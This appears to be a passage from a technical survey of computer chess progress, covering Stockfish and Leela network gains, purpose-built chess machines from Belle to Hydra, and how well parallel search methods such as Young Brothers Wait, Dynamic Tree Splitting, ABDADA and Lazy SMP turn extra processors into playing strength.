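Chess engines used null-move pruning and late move reductions before Stockfish existed, so this total does not include the value measured for them in the ablations. The progress since version 7 came from improving such techniques and adding new ones.

The figures for later gains come from the developers' release notes, which report tests run under other conditions. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo over version 15. Monroe and colleagues put version 17 about 46 points above version 16 after 14 months of work. Versions 18 and 19, both from 2026, added up to 46 and 44 more points, respectively.

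Both 2026 Stockfish releases changed the inputs to the network. Stockfish 18 added direct information about which pieces are threatened, and Stockfish 19 removed redundant threat inputs and added information about pairs of pawns. Stockfish 19 also removed a second, smaller network that had scored some positions less accurately. The release notes give only the total gain, which also includes changes to the search and better use of the processor.

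Elo gains reported for whole releases, like those for single techniques, do not carry over reliably to other test conditions. For example, the developers announced version 11 as 50 Elo stronger than its predecessor, about twice the gain it showed in the five-second tournament from standard openings.

### A new network for Leela

Leela Chess Zero gained more from changing its type of network than Stockfish has gained from any recent release. Leela's older networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighboring squares. Chessformer, the design that Monroe and colleagues describe, is a transformer, which can relate any square directly to any other. It also learns which squares matter to each other in a given position, so it can link a rook, for example, to the squares along its lines of movement.

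Monroe and colleagues compared a Chessformer with 191 million parameters and an older convolutional network with 195 million. Both ran inside Leela on the same graphics cards and with the same time limits. They played 2,000 games at each of three limits, averaging about 8, 16 and 32 seconds per side plus a small increment. Chessformer won by 112, 111 and 105 Elo, with a margin of error of 7. It uses about 39 percent fewer arithmetic operations per position, so the gain did not come from a larger network or more computation per position.

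The two networks came from different training runs, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the design. A smaller experiment did, using networks of about 4 million parameters that were trained on the same data and differed only in how they represented the relations between squares. The network with Chessformer's method was 83 Elo stronger than the one with the simplest alternative. A Chessformer with 2.5 million parameters roughly matched the network with the simplest alternative while using about 60 percent as much computation.

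All the small networks played without search, which probably makes the difference look larger than it would be in a full engine. When the large networks played their top-ranked moves without search, Chessformer was 278 Elo stronger than the convolutional network, more than twice its lead in the full engine. Search corrects many of the weaker network's mistakes, so a better evaluation adds less when the engine also searches.

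### A few large steps or many small ones

Version 12 accounts for 28 to 33 percent of Stockfish's gain from version 7 to version 15, depending on the openings. The rest came from seven releases that each combined many small changes and gained between 24 and 97 Elo. On the lopsided openings, these seven releases gained 453 Elo in total, which would take more than 200 patches if a typical successful patch were worth 2 Elo and the gains were additive.

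Improvements have become harder to find. Dubslow (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638*, describes a change to how Stockfish uses stored results. The change needed 434,784 games to pass its short test and led by only 0.7 Elo. Corzo's change in 2020 needed about a fiftieth as many games, although it was tested under slightly different hypotheses.

Fishtest is well suited to finding small improvements, but both large steps came from elsewhere. NNUE was invented for shogi, and Chessformer adapted a type of network first developed for language. Stockfish's developers also say data from Leela is essential for training their networks.

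The network's eventual contribution was also larger than the jump of 2020. The three releases after that jump gained an average of 74 Elo each on lopsided openings, compared with 58 for the four before it, partly because the developers kept training better networks. Those later gains were smaller, but most of the improvements to the network would have been impossible without the 2020 jump.

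## Machines built only for chess, from Belle to Hydra

Between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s, several teams built computers that could only play chess. These machines searched much faster than the ordinary computers of their time, so their results give some idea of how much extra speed improved play when programs were otherwise similar. The comparison is imperfect because the builders also changed the search and evaluation to suit their circuits.

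### Belle's electronic chessboard

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon began building Belle at Bell Laboratories in 1977. By 1980 it had circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions, and it searched 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. *A short history of computer chess* gives a speed of 5,000 positions per second for supercomputers of the time. In 1982 Belle, which cost $17,000, beat Cray Blitz running on a $10 million supercomputer. In *Belle Chess Hardware*, Condon and Thompson (1988) name speed as the machine's advantage.

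Later chess machines inherited Belle's method of generating moves, which *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains in detail. The move generator is an electronic chessboard with a small circuit for each square. To find a capture, every piece of the side to move sends signals to the squares it attacks, and empty squares pass on the signals of bishops, rooks and queens. The generator selects the most valuable enemy piece that receives a signal. That piece's square then sends signals back in every direction from which a capture could come, and the generator selects the least valuable piece that can make the capture.

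The first move to come out is therefore the capture of the most valuable piece by the least valuable attacker, which is usually a good move for alpha-beta search to try first. The circuit considers every possible capture to find this move, which would be wasteful in a program but causes no delay here because the circuits for all the squares work at the same time.

Belle searched about 160,000 positions per second. Berliner (1988), in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, gives its best rating as 2203, compared with about 1900 for Chess 4.6, a leading program of the late 1970s, on a Cyber 176 supercomputer. If the Cyber searched about 5,000 positions per second, Belle was about 32 times as fast and gained about 200 Elo for each tenfold increase in speed. Belle and Chess 4.6 were different programs, but a single program showed a similar gain on faster hardware. Hsu, Campbell and Hoane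 (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, report that Chess 4.5 played more than 200 points better on the Cyber than on its regular machine, which was one-tenth as fast.

Home computers took about 17 years to match Belle's search speed. In early 1997 the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro searched between 140,000 and 350,000 positions per second, or 7 to 14 percent of the normal speed of one Deep Blue chip.

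HIARCS 6.0 led the Swedish SSDF list at the end of 1997 with a rating of 2418. Under SSDF's conversion, that is about 2570 on the American scale, or 2470 after the correction made in 2000. If HIARCS searched about as fast as other PC programs, it examined a similar number of positions per second to Belle, and better software had added roughly 270 to 370 points.

### HiTech and Deep Thought

Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University built HiTech in 1985. Its move generator used 64 chips, one for each square, and other circuits recognized patterns of pieces for evaluating positions. ICGA's *Hitech* page, which quotes a description from 1995, gives HiTech's speed as 120,000 positions per second, slightly below Belle's. Yet by July 1988 HiTech had an estimated rating of 2405, about 200 points above Belle's best.

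HiTech had already reached a rating of 2301 in December 1985. Berliner attributed its recent gains to better chess knowledge and search, with no increase in speed. The last hundred points took 30 months, partly because the group spent about a year rebuilding and debugging the pattern circuits. Opponents also became harder to beat. About a third of players refused to face computers, and most of the others came prepared, some after studying every HiTech game they could find.

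Feng-hsiung Hsu, then a student at the same university, fitted a refined version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip. The chip had about 36,000 transistors and took six months to design. Hsu and several colleagues used it first in a machine called ChipTest and then in Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions per second. In 1988 Deep Thought had a performance rating above 2650 on the American scale over 25 games.

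| Machine | Parts in circuits | Positions per second | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, early 1980s | Move generation, evaluation | 160,000 | 2203, American scale |
| HiTech, 1988 | Move generation, pattern recognition | 120,000 | 2405, American scale |
| Deep Thought, 1988 | Move generation, some chess knowledge | 700,000 | Above 2650 over 25 games, American scale |
| Deep Thought 2, 1995 | Move generation, more chess knowledge | 3 to 5 million | Close to 2600, international scale |
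| Deep Blue, 1997 | Move generation, evaluation, last plies of search | 200 million | About 2875 over six games, international scale |

Deep Thought was about 450 points stronger than Belle but only about four times as fast. At 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, the difference in speed would account for only about 130 of those points. Hsu and colleagues noticed that Deep Thought and, to a lesser degree, HiTech played well above the level that Belle's matches against itself predicted for their speed. They suggested that Belle had not been designed to make good use of greater speed, that newer programs searched more selectively, and that deep searches may need different chess knowledge in the evaluation.

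### Planning a machine to beat Kasparov

Deep Thought lost an exhibition match to Kasparov in October 1989. Hsu and Murray Campbell had just joined IBM, where they worked out how fast a machine would have to be to play Kasparov on equal terms. Kasparov's rating was about 350 points higher than Deep Thought's, and they allowed another 200 points because he had studied the machine's games.

Gaining 550 rating points at Belle's rate of about 200 per ply would take roughly three more plies. Each ply required about six times the speed, so the new machine had to be 6 × 6 × 6, or 216, times as fast as Deep Thought. That came to about 150 million positions per second.

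*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) quotes a simpler rule from C. J. Tan, who managed the project. Tan said in 1995 that each tenfold increase in speed should add 200 Elo, or about 60 per doubling. His rule predicts a smaller gain than the earlier calculation, in which 200 Elo for a sixfold increase works out to 257 for a tenfold one. By Tan's rule, gaining 550 points would require about 560 times Deep Thought's speed, or nearly 400 million positions per second.

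The next table compares Tan's rule with the progress of IBM's machines relative to Kasparov. Deep Thought 2 was about 200 points below him, and Deep Blue performed 60 points above him in 1997.

| Step | Increase in speed | Gain by Tan's rule | Actual gain against Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought to Deep Thought 2 | 4 to 7 times | 130 to 170 | About 150 |
| Deep Thought 2 to Deep Blue | 40 to 67 times | 320 to 365 | About 260 |
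| Deep Thought to Deep Blue | 286 times | 490 | About 410 |

Over the whole period, the machines gained about 167 Elo per tenfold increase in speed, compared with the 200 the rule predicts. The difference could easily be due to chance, because Deep Blue's rating comes from only six games. However, better evaluation and search must account for some of the 410 points gained, so speed alone probably added less than the rule predicts.

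Thompson and colleagues consider Tan's rule similar to their own estimate that a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of 242 Elo. Their estimate comes from comparing programs from different years, so it may also include gains from better software.

Regan recounts that two of the teams had disagreed around 1990 about how much greater speed could improve their machines' play. Berliner and colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's team projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that could search 14 or 15 plies and extend some lines beyond 30.

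Deep Blue reached only about 12 plies, although it followed forcing lines to about 40. Subtracting 200 points from the projected rating for each missing ply gives 2800 to 3000, which is consistent with its result in 1997. By then the team had also put a great deal of chess knowledge into the machine, so its success does not refute Berliner.

### Deep Blue's chips

Each of Deep Blue's 480 chips was a complete chess machine, with a move generator, an evaluation function and a search controller. The chip ran at about 20 to 25 MHz, far slower than the 180 MHz of a Pentium Pro, but it needed only about ten clock cycles per position, so it could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

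The evaluation took up about two-thirds of the chip's area, according to *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998), notes on a talk Hsu gave that year. The evaluation's fast stage took one cycle to add up the largest terms, such as material and piece placement. If the total was too close to the scores that mattered for the search, a slow stage scanned the board one column at a time for features such as king safety, pins and trapped pieces. At normal search depths, about 15 percent of positions needed the slow stage.

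Deep Blue divided each search between its 30 workstations and its chess chips. In a typical 12-ply search, one workstation searched the first four plies, all 30 together searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four and the captures beyond. The workstations handled less than 1 percent of the positions but controlled about two-thirds of the depth. Their part of the search was ordinary software, so the team could extend important lines there without changing the chips.

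The team had planned 1,024 chips and about a billion positions per second. The finished machine averaged 200 million, because the search could keep the chips busy only about a fifth of the time. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made it two to four times faster, which by Tan's rule would have added 60 to 120 points, but the team chose to work on chess knowledge instead.

Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, in 1996, helps to explain that choice. The machine was level after four games, but Kasparov found its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. His slides for the Hot Chips conference describe chip speed as "secondary" and fitting all the chess knowledge onto one chip as "paramount". Deep Blue's score rose from 2 points out of 6 in 1996 to 3.5 in 1997, which corresponds to a gain of about 180 Elo, but the matches were too short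 to measure the improvement reliably.

### One chip against a home computer

In early 1997 a hardware fault and a reduced clock rate slowed a single Deep Blue chip to 7 to 14 percent of its normal speed, about as fast as the quickest commercial program on a Pentium Pro. This let the team compare Deep Blue's design with PC programs at a similar speed. The chip played ten games against two of the best commercial programs and won them all.

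Hsu calculated with about 95 percent confidence that the slowed chip was at least 200 points stronger. His calculation is reasonable, since a player with a 200-point advantage would win ten games in a row only about 6 percent of the time if there were no draws. With 30 later games included, some played by several chips on one workstation, the score was 95 percent. Hsu warned that this overstated the difference in real strength, because the machine kept exploiting the same positional weaknesses in its opponents.

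The result shows that much of Deep Blue's strength did not come from the number of positions it searched. According to Fotland, Hsu credited the team's work to avoid typical computer weaknesses. But the chip could also evaluate each position in more detail than a PC program could. Hsu estimated that an ordinary processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for one position. At one instruction per clock cycle, a 180 MHz processor would search only 4,500 positions per second.

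A PC program with Deep Blue's evaluation would therefore have had to search far fewer positions. The chip and the PC program were equally fast only in nodes per second, and the chip still did much more work in the same time. Its extra chess knowledge was an improvement in the program that only special hardware made practical.

But these conversions into ordinary instructions are very uncertain. In 1995 Hsu and colleagues estimated 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position for an earlier version of the chip. Fotland's notes from 1998 give about 10,000, and the 1999 article gives up to 40,000. The revised chip did more work, but the same machine can look several times faster or slower depending on how someone estimates the equivalent program.

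### The price of putting a program into silicon

Deep Blue's first chip took more than three years to design, compared with six months for Deep Thought's move generator. Programs for ordinary computers kept improving during that time, and at the Swedish list's pace of about 57 points a year, a rival using home computers could expect to gain roughly 170 points. A programmer could also test a change to an ordinary engine within days, but a new circuit had to wait for the next version of the chip.

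The team made the value of each feature adjustable so that it could change the machine's priorities between games, as it did in 1997. But recognizing a feature that the designers had left out required new circuits. Hsu added a connection for an external chip that could recognize such features, though the team did not use it in the match.

The search on the chips was harder to change. Experiments suggested that Deep Blue would play significantly better if it kept extending important lines down to the quiescence search, but adding this to the chip seemed too risky in the time available. For the 1997 version, Hsu did add circuits that skipped some irrelevant moves in the last few plies. Late move reductions, which later became very valuable in Stockfish, would have needed another change to the chips, which searched more than 99 percent of Deep Blue's positions.

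Deep Blue searched roughly 600 to 1,400 times as many positions per second as the fastest PC program of 1997, but if each extra ply requires six times the work, that speed added only about four plies of depth. A PC engine could gain that much depth by searching more selectively, although the extra plies would be worth less.

The chips also used old manufacturing technology. Deep Blue's chips had features 0.6 microns wide, and Hsu estimated that a redesigned chip at 0.35 microns could search about 30 million positions per second. At 0.18 microns, a single chip could be faster than the whole 1997 machine. Hsu planned to sell a consumer version that might let a desktop computer beat the world champion by 2000, but it never reached the market.

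Ordinary computers soon reached Deep Blue's level. In a recollection published by Chess Tigers, Vladimir Kramnik describes using Fritz on a laptop to analyze Deep Blue's 1997 games before a match planned for 2001. Kramnik, who had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, was shocked to find that Fritz played better than Deep Blue.

Regan makes a more systematic comparison, using the engine Rybka 3 to judge how accurately players chose their moves and converting the result to the human rating scale. By this measure, Deep Blue played at 2850 in its 1997 games (margin of error 190), and Pocket Fritz, which ran on a mobile phone, played at 2905 in a 2009 tournament (margin of error 165). These margins are too wide to show which played better, but by 2009 a phone played at roughly the level of a machine that had needed 480 special chips.

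### Hydra and reprogrammable chips

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits a designer can change after it leaves the factory. It is usually slower than a chip made for a single purpose, but the designer can correct a mistake or add an evaluation term without manufacturing a new chip. The programmer Chrilly Donninger and the computer scientist Ulf Lorenz used FPGAs in Hydra, a chess machine of the early 2000s, and attached them to a cluster of ordinary computers. The computers handled the upper part of the search, and the FPGAs searched the last few plies and evaluated the positions.

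Hydra's developers could change its circuits between tournaments and add ideas that had proved useful in other engines, which removed much of the delay that had held back Deep Blue. Designing and testing a circuit still took more work than changing a program, and the evaluation had to fit on the chip.

Hydra is best known for beating Michael Adams in 2005, but other results suggest that its lead over commercial programs was small. Against human opponents in Bilbao in 2004, Hydra and Fritz both scored 3.5 out of 4, and at the same event a year later Hydra and Junior both scored 3 out of 4. Regan's analysis of the 2005 games rated Hydra's moves at 3080 and Junior's at 3085. Four games are far too few to prove that the programs were equal, and all three may have been so much stronger than their opponents that the scores could not show any difference between them.

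By then ordinary processors were becoming much better suited to chess. Newer ones could count the pieces or squares marked on a bitboard with a single instruction. Regan says that such improvements and 64-bit processing reduced the advantage of special hardware. Every new processor also made existing engines faster with little effort from their programmers, while a team with its own circuits had to redesign them to benefit from better chips.

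Spending on chess machines also became harder to justify. According to Fotland, Hsu estimated that the publicity from Deep Blue was worth $2 billion to IBM, but no later machine could be the first to beat the world champion. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the computers used for top-level chess peaked with Deep Blue and then fell. Once a commercial program on an ordinary computer could beat grandmasters, a faster machine was worth building only if it played better than other engines, which were improving quickly. No purpose-built machine after Hydra reached the top level of computer chess.

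### AlphaZero and the problem of equal hardware

Special hardware returned to chess in 2017 with AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero evaluates positions with a large neural network that would be very slow on an ordinary processor. DeepMind ran it on four tensor processing units, chips Google had designed for neural network arithmetic. Leela Chess Zero uses the same approach on graphics cards. Neither kind of chip contains circuits for chess, so programmers can change the network and the search freely. Programmers also benefit more than Hydra's builders could from chips developed for much larger markets.

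In its first published match, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Critics objected that Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with only 1 GB of memory for storing positions. It also had a fixed one minute per move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. In 2018 DeepMind published a 1,000-game match in which Stockfish had 32 GB of memory and the games had an ordinary time limit for the whole game. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. These changes addressed many of the objections to Stockfish's settings, but it was still unclear whether the hardware was equal.

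Stockfish searched about 60 million positions per second in that match, and AlphaZero searched about 60,000. But AlphaZero's four chips could do far more calculations per second than the 44 processor cores running Stockfish. Stockfish 8 could not have used those chips, because it had no neural network.

Comparing the engines at equal cost or equal electricity use would be more practical, since it would show which plays better for a given budget. The answer could change with each new generation of chips, even if neither program improved. For the same reason, a newer processor or a cheaper graphics card could have reversed Leela's narrow lead over Stockfish on the final SSDF list. Testers could run both engines on the same processor, but this would slow Leela's network so much that the result would be a poor measure of how well Leela plays on the hardware it was designed for.

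## How much extra processors add

Much of the computing power in the comparisons so far came from many processors working at once. Deep Blue had 480 chess chips, and the desktop processors hippke chose for 2013 and 2021 had 4 and 16 cores. An engine gains less from sixteen processors than from one that is sixteen times as fast, because each part of an alpha-beta search depends on results from the others.

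### Why the search is hard to divide

In Shannon's small tree, a single processor needs five evaluations, three for White's first move and one to rule out each of the other two. If three processors start together, each on a different White move, the first move's score of +1 is not yet available to rule out the others, so they evaluate all nine positions. They finish in the time of three evaluations, which is only 1.67 times as fast as one processor.

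Putting all three processors on White's first move works better. They evaluate the replies to that move simultaneously, and then two of them rule out the other moves while the third is idle. The search takes as long as two evaluations and is 2.5 times as fast as on one processor.

The speed-up is the time one processor needs for a search divided by the time several processors need for the same search. The parallel efficiency is the speed-up divided by the number of processors. Here, with three processors, the efficiency is 56 percent when each takes its own move and 83 percent when all begin with the same move.

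Marsland, Olafsson and Schaeffer (1984), in *Multi-Processor Game-Tree Search*, attribute the lost efficiency to three costs:

- Search overhead is the extra positions that a parallel search visits. Nine evaluations instead of five is an overhead of 80 percent.
- Synchronization overhead is the time processors spend waiting for each other.
- Communication overhead is the time they spend exchanging messages.

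*Parallel Game-tree Search* (Marsland and Popowich, 1984) explains that one processor may keep searching while another is still working out a score that would let it stop early. Sharing results more often avoids some of this wasted work but requires more messages between processors.

Suppose one processor searches a million positions per second and must visit 100 million to complete a 20-ply search, which takes 100 seconds. Sixteen such processors search 16 million positions per second. If the search overhead is 100 percent, they must visit 200 million positions, which takes 12.5 seconds. The speed-up is 8, so the efficiency is 50 percent. If the processors also spend a fifth of their time waiting, the search takes 15.6 seconds and the speed-up falls to 6.4.

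Nodes per second is therefore a poor measure of how well a parallel search works. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Parallel Search* page notes that programmers usually call the increase in nodes per second "scaling" and the reduction in time needed to reach a given depth "speedup".

### Splitting the work along the best line

In 1978, Gérard Baudet proposed having every processor search the whole tree, each for a different range of scores. The speed-up could not exceed a factor of about five or six, however many processors took part, because each processor still had to visit a minimal tree of its own.

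In 1981, Tony Marsland and Murray Campbell, who later worked on Deep Blue, described a better method called principal variation splitting. The principal variation is the line of best play from the previous, shallower round of the search. All the processors first follow this line to its end, then work back up it, dividing the remaining moves at each position among themselves. By then the first move at that position has a score, so each processor only has to check whether its moves beat that score.

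Marsland and colleagues tested the effect of extra processors by running the program Phoenix on 24 positions, searching seven plies deep. One processor took 145,207 seconds in total and four took 43,342, a speed-up of 3.35 and an efficiency of 84 percent. The four processors visited only 6 percent more positions than the single one, and messages between them took little time, so most of the lost efficiency came from processors waiting.

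The speed-up from four processors varied widely between positions, from 1.98 to 6.51. It can exceed four because a parallel search tries moves in a slightly different order and sometimes finds a good one sooner. In the position with the 6.51 speed-up, the four processors visited little more than half as many positions as the single processor. Results from a handful of positions can therefore be very misleading.

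Waiting becomes a much bigger problem with more processors. Every processor has to wait for the slowest remaining move before the search can go back up to the next position on the principal variation. When Robert Hyatt's team tested the method in Cray Blitz, 8 processors gave a speed-up of 4.1 and 16 gave only 4.6.

### Young Brothers Wait

Feldmann, Monien and colleagues (1989) published a method that can divide the work almost anywhere in the tree. Its main rule, Young Brothers Wait, is that one processor must finish the first move in a position before others start on the remaining moves, its "younger brothers". If the first move refutes the position, no processor needs to search the others. If it doesn't, its score gives the other processors a limit to work with. This is how the three processors saved time in Shannon's tree.

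Raphael Finkel and John Fishburn had already found theoretical support for starting with the first move. In 1982 they calculated that a simple division of the tree would give a speed-up of about p^0.5 with p processors. In 1983 they calculated that concentrating the processors on the first move would raise this to about p^0.8 for trees like those in chess. The two formulas give speed-ups of 4 and 9.2 for 16 processors, and 32 and 251 for 1,000 processors.

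Rainer Feldmann's program Zugzwang did better, reaching a speed-up of 126 on 256 processors in searches that took about 300 seconds each. The processors were busy about 83 percent of the time, equivalent to 212 processors working constantly, so together they must have visited roughly 70 percent more positions than one processor would have. With about 1,000 processors, Zugzwang ran more than 400 times as fast as on one, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

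Each of these processors searched about 3,000 positions per second, so 1,000 of them would search about 3 million. With a speed-up of 400, they reached a given depth only as fast as a single processor searching 1.2 million positions per second would.

### Letting idle processors choose where to help

Hyatt used Dynamic Tree Splitting to reduce the time processors spent waiting in Cray Blitz. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Dynamic Tree Splitting* page, each busy processor records the state of its search in shared memory. An idle processor looks through these records and picks a position where it can help, preferably one where every move will probably need searching. The busy processor then copies the position, the current limits and the list of remaining moves to a shared area, and both processors take moves from that list.

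The team tested three methods on 24 positions from a game Cray Blitz played in 1993. Enhanced principal variation splitting is an intermediate version of the older method.

| Method | 2 processors | 4 | 8 | 16 | Efficiency on 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal variation splitting | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 29% |
| Enhanced version | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 38% |
| Dynamic Tree Splitting | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 11.1 | 69% |

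These results are famous but disputed. Vincent Diepeveen, another chess programmer, attacked them in 2002 because the published search times and node counts looked as if someone had calculated them from the speed-ups. Hyatt (2004) confirmed this in *Let's talk about fraud*. He wrote that he had calculated the speed-ups from measured times, but a disk crash later destroyed most of the logs. When a referee asked for times and node counts, he worked backward from the speed-ups.

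The node counts in the article therefore provide no independent check on its speed-ups, and nobody can now recalculate the speed-ups from the original logs. But later programs have achieved similar speed-ups on the same positions. Another engine reached 10.1 on 16 cores. In *Actual speedups from YBWC and ABDADA on 8+ core machines*, Hyatt reported 15.3 on 20 cores for his later program Crafty, which used a version of Young Brothers Wait. His rule of thumb for Crafty was a speed-up of 1 + 0.7 × (N − 1) for N processors, which gives 3.1 for 4 processors and 11.5 for 16.

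Dynamic Tree Splitting is hard to write, so few programmers adopted it. Most chess programs use a recursive search routine, which calls itself for each new position, and the system stores the state of the unfinished calls where other processors can't easily use it. Cray Blitz did not search recursively, so its team could share the state of its search more easily.

### ABDADA

Weill (1996) found a simpler way to coordinate the processors, called ABDADA. The processors all start at the root of the tree and share one transposition table. Each entry also records how many processors are searching that position. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *ABDADA* page, a processor always searches the first move, then any moves that no other processor is searching, and then the rest.

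In ABDADA, the processors divide the tree without assigning work to each other, and the search can stay recursive. Weill found that the recursive search was 30 percent faster than a non-recursive one. His program Frenchess used ABDADA on 128 processors at the 1995 world championship and tied for fourth place with a prototype of Deep Blue.

In *ABDADA speedup results*, Shawul measured an average speed-up of 1.64 on two processors. The two processors searched 1.89 times as many nodes per second as one but had to visit 1.47 times as many nodes. Dividing these averages gives a speed-up of only 1.29. The measured average is higher because Shawul averaged the speed-ups of individual positions, and a few lucky positions had very large speed-ups. Excluding these but keeping the unlucky positions gives an average of about 1.4.

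### Deep Blue's 480 chips

According to the Deep Blue team's 2002 paper, 24 chips on one workstation averaged about 7 times the speed of a single chip in positions with many long forcing lines (about 30 percent efficiency) and 18 times in quieter ones (about 75 percent). The team could only estimate the full machine's efficiency indirectly, at about 8 percent in forcing positions and 12 percent in quiet ones.

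By these figures, 480 chips did the work of about 38 to 58 perfectly used ones, and most of the loss came from waiting. In quiet play the machine searched about 200 million positions per second, which 80 to 100 chips could have searched without waiting. Roughly 30 to 40 percent of those positions must therefore have been extra work. The machine's speed fell to about 100 million positions per second in forcing play and averaged 126 million over the 1997 match.

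Forcing positions are especially hard to divide among processors because a few lines are much longer than the rest, so most processors run out of work while a few finish the long lines. Deep Blue was also unusually hard to keep busy because its workstations had to hand out short searches to very fast chips.

### Lazy SMP

Most leading engines now use Lazy SMP, in which every thread (a separate stream of work for a processor) searches the whole tree from the root. The threads share little besides the transposition table. When one thread reaches a position that another has already searched deeply enough, it uses the stored result instead of searching again.

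If all the threads did the same thing at the same time, adding more would gain nothing. Small timing differences gradually send them to different parts of the tree, but early programs that relied on this gained little even from two processors. A participant in *Lazy SMP* explains that the main new idea was to start threads at different search depths. In *"How To" guide to parallel-izing an engine*, the programmer lucasart says that giving half the threads a different depth gains a lot of Elo.

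Lazy SMP can improve an engine's play even if the engine reaches each depth hardly any sooner. Suppose eight threads are searching to about 20 plies, and some have already started on 21. A thread still on 20 can use results from these deeper searches, which are stored in the shared table. The threads also try moves in different orders, so one may fully search a good move that another would have searched only to a reduced depth. When the main thread finishes 20 plies, it has therefore examined the position more thoroughly than a single thread would have at the same nominal depth.

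Programmers call this a thicker or wider search. One participant in *SMP SF Formula* warns that it has made time to depth unreliable as a measure for almost all engines of the past five years. Playing strength includes the benefit of a wider search as well as a deeper one, so the fairest test is to play matches and find how much extra time a single-threaded copy would need to equal the multi-threaded engine.

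In tournaments on large machines, Lazy SMP seems to work better than Young Brothers Wait. According to a post in *Lazy SMP and "lazy cluster" experiments*, Stockfish with Young Brothers Wait beat Komodo on one core but lost badly to it on 16 to 32 cores, where Komodo used Lazy SMP. After Stockfish switched to Lazy SMP, it also won on 16 to 44 cores. Houdini improved similarly when it switched in version 5. The engines changed in other ways too, but Stockfish was already ahead on one core, so a weaker search or evaluation probably didn't cause its losses. Another engine author in the thread still found Young Brothers Wait best in his own program, so the choice may depend on the engine and on how carefully its programmer has tuned each method.

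### Doubling threads and doubling time in Stockfish

The most direct comparison of threads and time comes from tests on the *Useful data* page that predate Stockfish's neural network. One side had either eight threads or eight times as much time, and the other had one thread and the normal time limit.

| Normal time per side | Gain from 8 threads | Gain from 8 times the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | 327 Elo | about 393 Elo |
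| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | 179 Elo | 218 Elo |

Each doubling of threads added an average of 109 Elo in the shorter games, compared with 131 for each doubling of time. In the longer games, the averages were 60 for threads and 73 for time.

The Stockfish page divides these gains and reports an efficiency of 82 to 83 percent. This is a ratio of Elo gains, not parallel efficiency. Eight times the time is three doublings, and 82 percent of three doublings is 2.46, or a speed-up of about 5.5. The parallel efficiency is then about 70 percent at both time limits. This estimate is slightly too high, because later doublings add less Elo than earlier ones. The margins of error are also wide, and in the longer games the true speed-up could be from about 4.5 to 6.7.

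The loss is much smaller with two threads. In the forum discussion *Stockfish 8*, the engine with two threads finished only 6 Elo (±5) behind a copy with twice as much time. Doubling the time added about 90 Elo at that time limit, so Laskos calculated a speed-up of 2^(1 − 6/90), or about 1.91.

More recent tests by Stockfish's developers measured efficiency without the Elo conversion. The developers limited the number of nodes each side could search, then raised the multithreaded copy's limit until it was as strong as the single-threaded copy. With 64 threads, it needed about twice as many nodes, so the efficiency was about 50 percent. The single-threaded copy had 240 million nodes per game plus 2.4 million per move, which 64 threads can search in seconds. Efficiency was higher when both copies had larger limits.

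The developers extended this trend to the much longer games of major engine tournaments and estimated that more than 300 threads could be at least 80 percent efficient. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated to budgets about 2,000 times as large as any they had tested. It also assumes that nodes per second grow in proportion to the number of threads, but processors often slow down when all their cores are busy. More threads also fill the transposition table faster. Stockfish's FAQ recommends 64 megabytes for a one-minute game on one thread and 512 megabytes for the same game on eight threads.

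Thread counts can also be misleading because many processors can run two threads on each core, a feature called hyperthreading, but the two threads share most of the core's circuits. In *Diminishing returns and hyperthreading*, a second thread on the same core added only 14 Elo to Stockfish 8 in 10-second games, and going from four threads to eight on four cores added 7. At 90 to 146 Elo per doubling of speed, 14 Elo is equivalent to a speed-up of 7 to 11 percent.

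Stockfish still benefits from very large machines. In *Stockfish and serious hardware*, Jouni reported that 384 threads beat 64 by 94 Elo in a test, or about 36 Elo per doubling. Going from 192 threads to 384 with hyperthreading added 22 Elo. Almost 80 percent of the games in that comparison were draws, and counting only wins and losses gives a gap of 113 Elo. Another participant recalled that an earlier version of Stockfish had gained only 6 Elo when going from 16 cores to 32. Stockfish's developers have since removed a limit of 1,024 threads.

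The gains look even smaller on lists of today's strongest engines. In results from March 2026, Stockfish 18 was only 10 points stronger on four cores than on two, with about nine in ten games drawn. Bicknell, in *SMP SF Formula*, asked whether multithreading works badly with neural networks or whether extra thinking time now adds less too. Extra time does add less, since doubling it gave Stockfish 14, which already had a network, only 12 to 26 Elo in long games from balanced openings. The 10-point gain is therefore poor evidence that the parallel search is failing.

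### What a core count is worth

Good parallel engines have reached about 70 to 77 percent efficiency on 8 to 20 processors, so counting cores overstates the usable computation by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4. The factor is about 2 for Stockfish with 64 threads in very fast games, and it was between 8 and 12 for Deep Blue as a whole.

Correcting for this lowers Hyatt's estimate of a roughly 900-fold increase in Crafty's speed since the Pentium, which counted all eight cores of the newer machine in full. By his rule, eight cores are 5.9 times as useful as one, so the useful increase was closer to 660-fold. The correction matters less for hippke's comparison of Stockfish 3 and 13, because both processors had several cores. The same rule makes 16 cores 3.7 times as useful as 4, which reduces the hardware gain from 8-fold to 7.4-fold and hardware's share of the doublings from 38 to 37 percent. If the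 extra cores had been only half as useful as their number suggests, hardware's share would have been 29 percent.

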